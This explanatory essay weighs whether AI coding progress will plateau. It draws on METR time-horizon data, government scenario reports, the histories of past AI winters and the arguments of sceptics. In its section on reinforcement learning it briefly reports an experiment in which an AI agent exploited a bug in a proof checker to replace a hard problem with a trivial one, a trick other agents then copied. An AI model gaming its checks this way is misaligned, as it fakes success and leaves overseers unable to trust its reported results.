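# The "AI winter" scenario: a long plateau in which people are still needed to build software

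## What the plateau scenario says, and what AI does in software today

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write computer code, and since about 2020 the best of them have become much better at it every year. In the plateau scenario, the abilities of the best AI systems hardly improve for a period of years, while companies still need people to build software. People often describe this scenario as the next "AI winter", but that term refers to a period of sharply reduced funding and interest in AI research, like those of the 1970s and 1980s.

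In the plateau scenario, frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, nearly stop improving before AI can build software without people, and the plateau lasts for years. The length matters because employers and investors could wait out nine months without a better model, but five years would change whom they train and what they build. The timing matters even more, because a plateau that began after AI had learned the whole job would not help keep developers in work.

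Much could still change during such a plateau, because companies could keep making existing models cheaper, building them into products and learning how to use them.

### Funding and capability are separate questions

In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published a set of AI scenarios called *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The paper names a drastic fall in investment as one possible cause of a stall. It adds that technical limits might stop progress while investment stays high. In that case there would be a plateau but no AI winter.

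The two can also happen together. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a scenario close to this, in which investment in the United States stalls and a shortage of data limits progress.

| | Funding falls sharply | Funding holds up or grows |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities stall** | AI winter and plateau together. CFG's imagined case comes close: data run short and US investment stalls. | Plateau without an AI winter. Imagined case from Hobbs and colleagues: technical limits stop progress while investment stays high. |
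| **Capabilities keep improving** | AI winter without a plateau. Imagined case: investors pull out, and researchers go on improving models with better algorithms. | Neither. This is the situation of late 2026. |

An AI winter without a plateau is the hardest of these to picture today, because progress has depended so heavily on money, but it is conceivable. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, models could improve on a flat budget. Researchers disagree about how much finding better algorithms depends on ever larger experiments, so a funding collapse might slow this source of progress too.

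Evidence for an AI winter is therefore not direct evidence for a plateau, or vice versa. For example, a crash in the share prices of AI companies would be a reason to expect an AI winter, but only indirectly a reason to expect a plateau.

### What developers and coding agents each do

Before any code is written, a developer has to find out what users want, choose a design and split the work into pieces. Someone also has to take responsibility for the software when it breaks. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision, now do much of the work between these stages. The developer describes a change in ordinary language. The agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass or it reaches a limit on time or cost. The developer then reviews the changes and accepts them,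 rejects them or asks for more.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which participants tried to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. Each participant had eight hours of active working time and the help of one of two Anthropic models, assigned at random. People working with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people working with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A person was in charge in every case, so this figure compares the two models and does not measure how much the person contributed.

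The same script helps explain the terms people use to argue about AI progress. Each run uses compute. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned from data. Scaling means improving models by using more compute, data and parameters, and it has driven most of the progress of the past decade. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the compute used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, while the data grew 2.6-fold and the number of parameters 2.4-fold. A faster script lets the same processors train on more examples in a day, so the METR task is a small piece of AI research.

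Developers keep scaling because the returns have been regular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, says that a tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and that this pattern has held while models grew about a millionfold. It describes these "scaling laws" as empirical regularities that may break down beyond the range anyone has tested. They also apply to technical measures of performance, and a model can improve on those without becoming more useful to a paying customer.

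### How to measure the length of a task

The most common measure of coding agents is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. If a good engineer who has never seen the fine-tuning script needs six hours to double its speed, that is a six-hour task, even if an agent finishes it in forty minutes.

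METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which in simplified form is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task for a person, h the time horizon, and b a number that says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

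The choice of a 50% success rate matters a great deal to anyone who wants to lay off a developer. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, had a time horizon of 137 minutes at that rate, but Hobbs and colleagues give only 26 minutes at an 80% success rate. Those two figures put b at about 0.83, and on the same curve GPT-5 would still have failed about one in eight 14-minute tasks. The failures were also concentrated in certain tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

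METR also warns that a time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean an agent can do an employee's full day of work. The professionals METR uses for comparison start each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would, and an employee who knows the code would be faster. The tasks are also tidier than real jobs, with complete instructions and answers that a program can check. Agents scored substantially lower when METR had people judge their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

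### A stall, a slowdown, and where AI stands already

Hobbs and colleagues drew on published research, interviews with nine experts in computer science and robotics, and extrapolations of past trends. Their evidence runs to October 2025. They describe four paths to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They assign no probabilities because, they say, the evidence cannot rule out any of the four. The experts expected levels of ability in 2030 that matched slowing or continued progress, though some thought a stall was plausible.

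In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They know a great deal and finish short, well-defined tasks, but lose coherence on long ones and depend on people for detailed instructions, context and review. For software, the paper sets the limit at four-hour tasks, roughly double GPT-5's 137 minutes. It compares the plateau to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound.

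"Progress Slows" has no such ceiling. The paper compares it to the discovery of antibiotics, which continued at a lower rate after the 1960s once researchers had exhausted the easy finds. Each doubling of the time horizon takes 30% longer than the last, so the first takes seven months, the next about nine, and the one after that about twelve. The time horizon for software tasks reaches two days by mid-2030. The paper counts 24-hour days, so this means about 48 hours of skilled work, or twelve times the limit in a stall. Someone who says that AI progress "is slowing" may therefore expect a very different 2030 from someone who says that it "is stopping". The difference would become less clear over a longer period. If the same rule held into the 2030s, the seventh doubling would take nearly three years, and many people would by then speak of a plateau.

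The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. The least dramatic, "Slow Burn", is a slowdown rather than a full stop. The OECD worked with Bengio and colleagues to include its own four scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which accordingly treats everything from stagnation to AI that exceeds human cognitive performance as plausible by 2030. The plateau therefore has some official standing as a case to prepare for, but not as a forecast.

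AI models have already passed the four-hour time horizon that the OECD described as the limit in a stall. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, a warning that would have had little point if the best models had still been near four. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. A plateau that began today would therefore be well above the one in the OECD's scenario, though it is hard to say by how much. Hobbs and colleagues themselves allowed for this, noting that progress might continue rapidly until 2027 and only then level off.

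Their description of AI as dependent on people has held up better than their numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models some of its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it expects of human work. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including newer flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard for an employee.

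Graphic design is not programming, so this is only indirect evidence about software. METR ran a test closer to AI developers' work, asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results suggest that in late 2026 agents can carry out long tasks that someone has defined well, but are much weaker at deciding what is worth doing. They don't show whether that weakness will last.

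### A test for when people become unnecessary

The third condition of the scenario, that the halt comes before AI can build software without people, needs a more precise test because agents already build small programs from a one-line request, and nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would correspond to building all software. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, avoids this problem with a milestone called the Automated Coder. This is an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

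Suppose a company had to choose between keeping its engineers, who would then write all code without AI, and keeping its AI but letting all the engineers go. It has an Automated Coder once it would choose the AI. This definition is better than a benchmark score because it rests on a decision with money at stake. It also sets a lower bar than "people no longer add anything", since a company might prefer AI alone to engineers alone but still do best with both. That company would have an Automated Coder and keep paying engineers.

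The milestone covers only coding. Choosing which experiments to run is research, and the same group has another milestone for that, the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

A larger omission is that the Automated Coder milestone concerns AI companies, which employ a small part of the world's developers. These companies have abundant compute and staff who work with agents all day. A hospital or bank may run decades-old programs that few people understand and for which someone must be legally accountable, so it could need developers long after a leading AI company had stopped needing them. But AI companies' software is also harder to write than most, so a shop that wants a simple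 website might stop needing a developer years before the milestone is reached. If frontier models stop improving before they reach the Automated Coder, people will still be needed for the most demanding software, but AI may already have taken over some of the simpler work.

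## The argument from the two past AI winters

The most familiar reason to expect a plateau is that AI has disappointed people before. Researchers promised machines that would translate, converse and reason, and governments and companies funded the work. The results fell well short, and the sponsors cut funding for years. The usual dates for the two AI winters are about 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, though historians disagree about both.

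Two cases are weak evidence, so the argument is stronger when it rests on a mechanism. AI systems tend to succeed first on small, simple problems, and sponsors conclude that harder ones will soon be solved. When they aren't, sponsors who were funding the field for that promise withdraw their money, and the field loses years. Today's coding agents also do much better on well-defined tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended work, so they might be at an early point in the same sequence. The strength of this argument depends on what went wrong in the past and what exactly stopped.

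### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and worked on 49 selected sentences. Over the next decade, the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation funded research on machine translation, mainly to read Soviet science. They then asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and in 1964 it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC).

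The outcome was ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966). The committee first asked whether anyone needed more translation, and found little sign that anyone did. About 500 translators were looking for work through the government employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. Studies suggested that scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less.

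ALPAC counted only unedited output as machine translation, and concluded that nobody had achieved it for general scientific text or was about to. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editors could fix the text, but edited machine output cost the Air Force $36 per thousand Russian words, while outside translators charged $33.

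ALPAC also printed some of the 1954 sentences after samples from four systems of the mid-1960s, and the older sentences were easier to read. The committee called early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this compared a small system built for a fixed list of sentences with general systems, two of them still experimental, translating unprepared text. The objection is a fair defence of the researchers, but for a forecaster it confirms the committee's point, because success on selected sentences gave very little indication of when systems would be able to translate general text.

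According to Hutchins, the ALPAC report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for some twenty years. ALPAC put the government's spending over the previous decade at about $20 million, but Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is nearer the truth, partly because much of the Air Force's money seems to have gone into computer equipment. The committee had not wanted all the research to end. After reviewers worried that sponsors would also cut computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, the committee's chairman proposed funding it at $2.5–3 million a year.

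The sponsors had started to withdraw before ALPAC reported. Nelson (1967) said in *Science* that they had been growing more pessimistic and cutting funds for four or five years. ALPAC's accounts show a less steady decline. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to under $0.6 million in 1962, rose to $2 million in 1964, then fell again. Even so, the technology had disappointed its sponsors well before the report appeared, so the report can't be what stopped progress.

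### The Lighthill report and the cuts of the 1970s

In Britain, the Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The council printed it with replies from four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

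Lighthill saw some respectable results in practical automation and in computer models of the brain and mind. He mainly criticized the work that was supposed to connect the two, which he called "building robots". By this he meant machines and programs that imitated human abilities, such as stacking blocks or playing chess, without doing a useful job. He found progress there so discouraging that he doubted whether AI was a coherent field. Yet respected scientists had written to him that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

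Lighthill's general explanation for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion. If a program plans by trying every sequence of actions, with ten options at each step, it has 100,000 sequences to try for a five-step plan and ten billion for a ten-step plan. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further ahead in the same time. He concluded that programs succeeded only where researchers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements.

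Lighthill's diagnosis does not easily apply to current models. Faster computers did little to overcome the combinatorial explosion, whereas scaling has so far improved modern models predictably. Anyone who expects this improvement to end soon needs a different explanation.

Lighthill's report was also less independent than it looked. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave him a preliminary steer, and the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) describes it as "quite a strong steer". The American AI pioneer John McCarthy pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many researchers but cited none of their papers. McCarthy also replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. The report therefore seems more useful as an example of how a funder came to act on its doubts than as evidence about AI's prospects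 in 1973.

According to an overview published with the online text of Lighthill and colleagues, Lighthill's report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme began with a review meeting in September 1982. Some universities continued their AI research in the meantime. In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, Lighthill claimed that his report had "greatly helped" AI at Edinburgh.

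In 1969 the US Congress required the defence research agency (ARPA, later DARPA) by law to fund work with a military purpose instead of open-ended research. In 1974 the agency cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract for speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University. It had hoped for a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands, but the system it got could recognise speech only if the words came in a particular order.

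The historian Thomas Haigh denies that the 1970s were an AI winter. Membership of the special interest group on AI in the main American computing society rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. This shows that interest in AI was growing quickly, but people can keep joining a society while large laboratories lose their contracts. Because interest grew while funding fell, the 1970s were at most a partial AI winter.

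### Expert systems, Lisp machines and two national projects

In the 1980s, companies put Lighthill's observation about built-in knowledge to commercial use with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON, or R1, to check that customers' orders contained all the parts they needed, saving the company an estimated $40 million over six years. By 1985 companies around the world were spending over $1 billion on AI, most of it on their own AI departments.

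Many AI programs ran on Lisp machines, computers built specially for Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers preferred. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, and an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared in about a year. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems ran Lisp well by then, so customers had little reason to buy special hardware. Lisp programs still worked, and the manufacturers lost their revenue because computing had improved, which is almost the opposite of a plateau.

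Expert systems declined more slowly, and for technical reasons. By the early 1990s even XCON had become too expensive to maintain. Such systems could not learn, so people had to update their rules by hand. They could also give absurd answers to unusual inputs. This is the part of the second AI winter that most resembles a plateau, because companies had a method that worked, but past a certain point more effort barely improved it.

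Governments had made larger promises. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which was meant to produce computers that could converse, translate, interpret pictures and reason like people. The project ended in June 1992 without meeting these goals. Britain had responded with the Alvey programme, and the United States with the Strategic Computing Initiative. The US Department of Defense spent about $1 billion on the initiative between 1983 and 1993, but some of that went to chips and computer design rather than AI.

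By 1985 the initiative had 92 projects at 60 institutions. Two years later Jack Schwarz took over the DARPA office that ran it. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding "deeply and brutally", as the historian Pamela McCorduck put it. Insiders also blamed poor organisation and the difficulty of making the parts work together, but much depended on one official's opinion.

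### The warning of 1984

The term "AI winter" became known through a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Popular accounts wrongly say that the researchers Roger Schank and John McDermott warned there of a chain reaction in which pessimism would spread from researchers to the press, funders would make severe cuts, and serious research would then end. Neither man argued for such a sequence, and it does not appear in the published transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

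Drew McDermott of Yale University, who chaired the panel, described an AI winter. In his worst case, the Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse within five years because its autonomous vehicles did not work. Japan would give up, every start-up would fail, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to get money. He thought even a milder version was unlikely.

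Schank expected trouble from business, and called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". Large companies were setting up AI groups whose staff had little training in the subject. He feared that the companies' executives would be disappointed and complain to the most senior officials in the Department of Defense, who would then turn against AI research. John McDermott, of Carnegie Mellon, doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. He thought people who received something helpful, even if it was less than they had hoped for, would simply become better informed.

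The popular version of the chain fits later events only in part:

- **Pessimism among researchers** did come early. Drew McDermott spoke of "deep unease" among experienced colleagues. Schank said that problems he had once expected to solve in ten years might take him more than fifty.
- **Pessimism in the press** may have come late. *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, part of a later debate about Lighthill's appointment, cites a *Wall Street Journal* headline about slow growth and big cutbacks in the AI industry. It dates from July 1990, three years after the market for Lisp machines collapsed. One headline proves little, but this one followed the losses.
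- **Funding cuts** did happen, but the reasons on record are Schwarz's low opinion of the technology and the programme's internal problems, not bad publicity.
- **The end of serious research** did not happen.

Drew McDermott's worst case was closer to what happened, though it took longer than five years. Most of the companies that specialised in Lisp had failed by the early 1990s, Texas Instruments and Xerox had left the field, and many researchers later called their work "machine learning" or "informatics". The renaming had begun before the cuts. An audience member from a large company told the 1984 panel that his group was already trying to drop the term "AI". But the vehicles did drive, and the programme met some of its goals for autonomous navigation.

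Schank was right that companies would lose interest, but there is no clear evidence that the companies' complaints caused the defence cuts. John McDermott was too optimistic about funding. His view that useful systems would keep their supporters was partly right, since XCON lasted for years but eventually cost too much to maintain.

### What stopped, and what continued

| Episode | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
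|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation, 1966 | Most government funding | About 20 years | Projects at Wayne State University until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975; progress in Europe and Japan |
| British AI, 1973 | Major new programmes | Almost 10 years | Research at a few universities |
| US defence funding, 1974 | A large speech contract and much open-ended support | Until about 1983 | Projects with military goals; growth in the number of researchers |
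| Lisp machines, 1987 | Manufacturers' revenue | For good | Lisp programs, on cheaper computers |
| Strategic Computing, 1987–88 | Much of the AI funding | Until the programme ended in 1993 | A few projects, including one on military logistics |
| Fifth Generation, 1992 | The project itself | For good | Other computing research |

The table probably overstates the cuts of the 1970s. Ron Ohlander, a DARPA official on the 1984 panel, said that most of the agency's AI programme had survived the retreat from speech recognition, though he had not been there at the time and was relying on others' accounts.

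Funding or revenue fell in every one of these cases. Capability is harder to judge, because the answer depends on whether one looks at a single method or the whole field. Expert systems and translation by hand-written rules nearly stopped advancing, but researchers made progress with other methods. In the mid-1980s, John Hopfield, David Rumelhart and others revived neural networks, the approach behind today's models, after more than ten years of little funding. Companies later built techniques used by the Carnegie Mellon speech group into commercial products, and sales of speech recognition reached $4 billion by 2001. DART, the logistics program that survived Schwarz's cuts, went into service in 1991. By 1995 it had saved the US military as much as DARPA had spent on AI in the previous 30 years.

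This record is stronger evidence against a general plateau than against a plateau in any particular job. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, told Nelson in 1967 that "freely usable" machine translation would arrive within four to five years. An employer who ignored this and kept hiring translators would have been right for decades, however much progress AI made elsewhere. Developers are in a similar position today. Their prospects depend on whether AI learns the rest of their work, which could take a long time even if AI advances rapidly in fields such as mathematics or drug discovery.

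In machine translation and expert systems, funding fell after the technology had disappointed people. The cuts may have prolonged the stall, but they did not start it. These cases therefore support the prediction that funding would fall if models stopped improving. They are much weaker evidence about whether models will stop improving, and in late 2026 the models are still getting better.

### How far present conditions resemble the past

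The clearest difference is who pays. Three government agencies supported American machine translation, with about 60% of the money coming from the Department of Defense, and a single council was the main source of funds for British AI. These bodies funded research in the hope of later benefits, and their officials would lose little by stopping. Private companies now pay for most frontier models, and they compete with each other, so one company's withdrawal would not end the research. But private funding also removes a step from the process Schank worried about, because disappointed executives could cut their own research budgets without having to persuade the government to cut its budgets.

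AI products also have far more users than they did before the past winters. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of the few places that used machine translation without human editing, told Nelson that 16 to 20 scientists had used it regularly over two years. When an audience member at the 1984 panel asked for successful expert systems other than R1, John McDermott could name only a handful, and he didn't know how much money most of them saved. OpenAI's ChatGPT had over 100 million users by January 2023, about two months after its release, and the number has grown a great deal since. People are therefore very unlikely to abandon AI as sponsors abandoned machine translation. Research on better models is less secure, since people could keep using the models they have.

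Customers now pay for coding agents, whereas machine translation in the 1960s could not compete with human translators on price. But commercial value may not be enough to prevent another winter. XCON saved its owner a lot of money and still became too expensive to maintain, because people had to write and revise its rules by hand. Models that learn from data avoid that problem, but each generation of frontier models has cost much more to train than the one before. Revenue that easily covers the cost of running today's models might not cover the cost of training their successors.

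AI still depends on a few large funders, as it did before the past winters, although the sums are much larger. As of August 2025, large technology companies were expected to invest $364 billion in AI that year. Adjusted for US inflation, this is more than 100 times what companies worldwide spent on AI in 1985. A small number of firms make most of this investment, and they have similar expectations, so they could all lose confidence at about the same time.

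The scale of private spending on AI could make a funding cut today more damaging to capabilities than the cuts of the 1970s and 1980s were, although some people take it as a sign that another AI winter is unlikely. In 1966, ALPAC estimated that $600,000 to $700,000 a year would support work "on a reasonably large scale" at one institution. A group of that size can survive on money from elsewhere, and the Texas translation project did restart in 1978 with funds from the German company Siemens. No university could afford to take over training frontier models. Even if spending only stopped growing, developers would lose much of the increase in compute that has driven recent progress.

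There are two reasons to think the damage would be limited. First, companies would still have the models, chips and data centres they had already paid for, and researchers might be able to rent computing power cheaply after a crash. Second, spending would be falling from a very high level. An 80% drop from the $364 billion of investment expected for 2025 would count as an AI winter, but it would still leave about $73 billion a year. That is more than the roughly $50 billion invested in AI in 2022, when ChatGPT came out and the current boom began, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

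## The argument that current methods are near their limit

Past AI winters give little reason to think that models will stop improving, so people who expect a plateau usually argue that today's training methods can improve models only so far and that frontier models are getting close to that limit. If AI still can't build software alone at that limit, companies will keep needing developers however much they spend on larger models.

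*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, calls this the "plateau and insufficiency" position. It combines two claims. The first is that extra compute and data will soon stop making models better. The second is that models may keep improving at many things without ever reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the review defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Only the first claim predicts a plateau. An AI that falls short of AGI might still write all of a company's code. The best-known sceptics mostly argue about AGI.

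### What the best-known sceptics now say

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Meta to start AMI Labs, considers large language models (LLMs) a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). LLMs, which power today's coding agents, learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and write by predicting one word after another. LeCun wants to build "world models" instead, which would learn how the physical world works and predict the results of actions. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. But his argument is weak evidence for a plateau in coding, because a Chinese report on his remarks says he also thinks LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, where he considers the sequences predictable (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

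In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He has since complained that many people misremember it, and says he argued only that scaling pure LLMs would not lead to AGI. He thinks AI also needs symbolic tools, meaning conventional programs that follow explicit rules. In 2026 he called Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM", because it surrounds a language model with a lot of ordinary code (Marcus, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*). In May, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools in Claude Code and called its success "complete vindication".

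That may be fair to his 2022 essay, but it makes the essay much less useful for forecasting software. If a model that can run ordinary programs counts as a hybrid, then a limit on pure LLMs does not limit the agents that developers use. Marcus now writes more about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he accepted that the models might be improving but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the investment.

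Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and later the start-up Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research would follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He thought 100 times more scale would make a difference but would not transform AI. "So it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers," he said, as quoted in *OpenAI cofounder says scaling compute is not enough to advance AI*.

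Eight months later, SSI announced an investment from the chipmaker Nvidia that would increase SSI's compute tenfold within a year. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). This is compatible with his 2025 statement, which doubted the existing recipe but not scaling in general. But he now says his company has a new recipe, and outsiders cannot check this because SSI has not released any notable models or papers. SSI also had a reason to sound confident, since CTech, citing Reuters, puts Nvidia's investment at $5 billion.

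In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks. Willison (2026) quotes Knuth as saying that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

### Where a limit might come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining prediction error, so adding compute brings diminishing returns. If ten times more compute cuts the error by 10%, for example, 100 times more cuts it by 19%. Progress has continued because companies have kept multiplying their compute. At the recent rate of about fourfold a year, Sutskever's 100-fold increase would take a little over three years.

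Diminishing returns therefore lead to a plateau only if compute stops growing, which depends largely on money and electricity, or if lower prediction error stops making models more useful. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on AI beyond human level, agrees that pretraining alone will not produce AGI, but companies have already added other stages of training.

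The most important of these is reinforcement learning (RL). A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Companies use RL to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

RL could grow very quickly at first because it used little compute. If it uses 1% of a company's training compute, doing ten times as much adds only 9% to the total. If it already uses half, doing ten times as much multiplies the total by 5.5. Sutskever said in 2025 that companies were spending more compute on RL than on pretraining, though he was going by what people said on Twitter. If he was right, RL can no longer grow much faster than total compute, which is a good reason to expect a slowdown but not a halt.

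RL also depends on good scoring. A program can easily check whether code passes its tests, but not whether the software is what the customer needed. Genewein and colleagues warn that progress might stall because nobody can produce good enough evaluations fast enough. In an experiment they describe, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents soon copied the trick. For software, poor scoring seems the most serious of the proposed limits. It would explain why agents in late 2026 do well on clearly defined tasks but are much worse at deciding what is worth doing.

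Text is also running short. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that models will use up the available high-quality, human-written public text between 2026 and 2032. Companies can train models on model-written text, but Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that doing this carelessly makes models stop improving or get worse. Training on model-written text works better when a model uses extra compute to search for good answers and the next model learns from the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in roughly this way. Code suits the method unusually well because a computer can run a generated program and discard it if it fails. A shortage of text is therefore a weaker reason to expect a plateau in coding than in work such as legal advice, where answers are much harder to check automatically.

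The last proposed limit is that models learn little after their release. Their parameters usually stay fixed, so whatever a model works out about a company's code is lost at the end of a session unless the system saves notes. A developer who has spent five years on a bank's payment system remembers why its strangest parts exist. Genewein and colleagues call such continual learning an open problem, but say many researchers are trying to solve it within current methods. SSI also wants its model to learn from deployment, which Sutskever discussed with Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. If the problem remains unsolved, it should protect people who maintain old, badly documented systems more than people who build new ones.

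Genewein and colleagues think current methods might reach their limits by the end of the decade, but consider it just as possible that progress will continue. Some of the obstacles they list may matter only after AI has learned to build software alone. One is the hypothesis that models trained on human ideas cannot form fundamentally new concepts. That might prevent an AI from discovering the next theory of physics, but most business software does not need new concepts.

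Sarma and colleagues suggest testing whether current methods are near their limit by looking at models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. The case for a limit becomes weaker if these models do well on unfamiliar tasks and long problems with many steps, and stronger if they still fail. Marcus cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop, so this evidence may arrive soon, although developing a family of models involves more than one training run.

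### A curve with a ceiling

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, looked for signs of a plateau in METR's time horizons. METR had found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, which is exponential growth and has no ceiling. Ge and colleagues instead fitted a logistic curve,

h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

where h is the time horizon, d the model's release date, γ the ceiling, δ₁ the steepness of the curve, and δ₂ a number that moves it earlier or later. A logistic curve looks exponential at first. It is steepest at its inflection point, where it has reached exactly half its ceiling, and then it levels off.

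The paper uses the 15 models that METR had labelled as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. METR had fitted the same kind of curve to earlier data and put the inflection point far in the future.

The date allows an estimate of the ceiling. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, lists time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, both on the original tasks. The curve should therefore have been at about 100 minutes in early June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

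Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had already reached 289 minutes on those tasks. This result alone does not refute the curve, because METR's uncertainty range ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Later results are harder to compare, since METR changed its set of tasks in January. GPT-5, for example, rose from 138 to 214 minutes without any change to the model, an increase of 55% and the largest in METR's list. Raising the curve's ceiling by 55% to allow for the new tasks gives just over five hours. Yet by May 2026 METR was warning about time horizons above 16 hours, and models have kept improving since, so the ceiling implied by the simple logistic curve was almost certainly too low.

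### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Long before its inflection point, a logistic curve is almost the same as

h ≈ γe^δ₂ · e^(δ₁d)

The ceiling γ appears only multiplied by e^δ₂, so early data cannot determine the two separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point later by one doubling time gives the same early curve. With a doubling time of seven months, a ceiling about 1,000 times higher delays the inflection point by less than six years.

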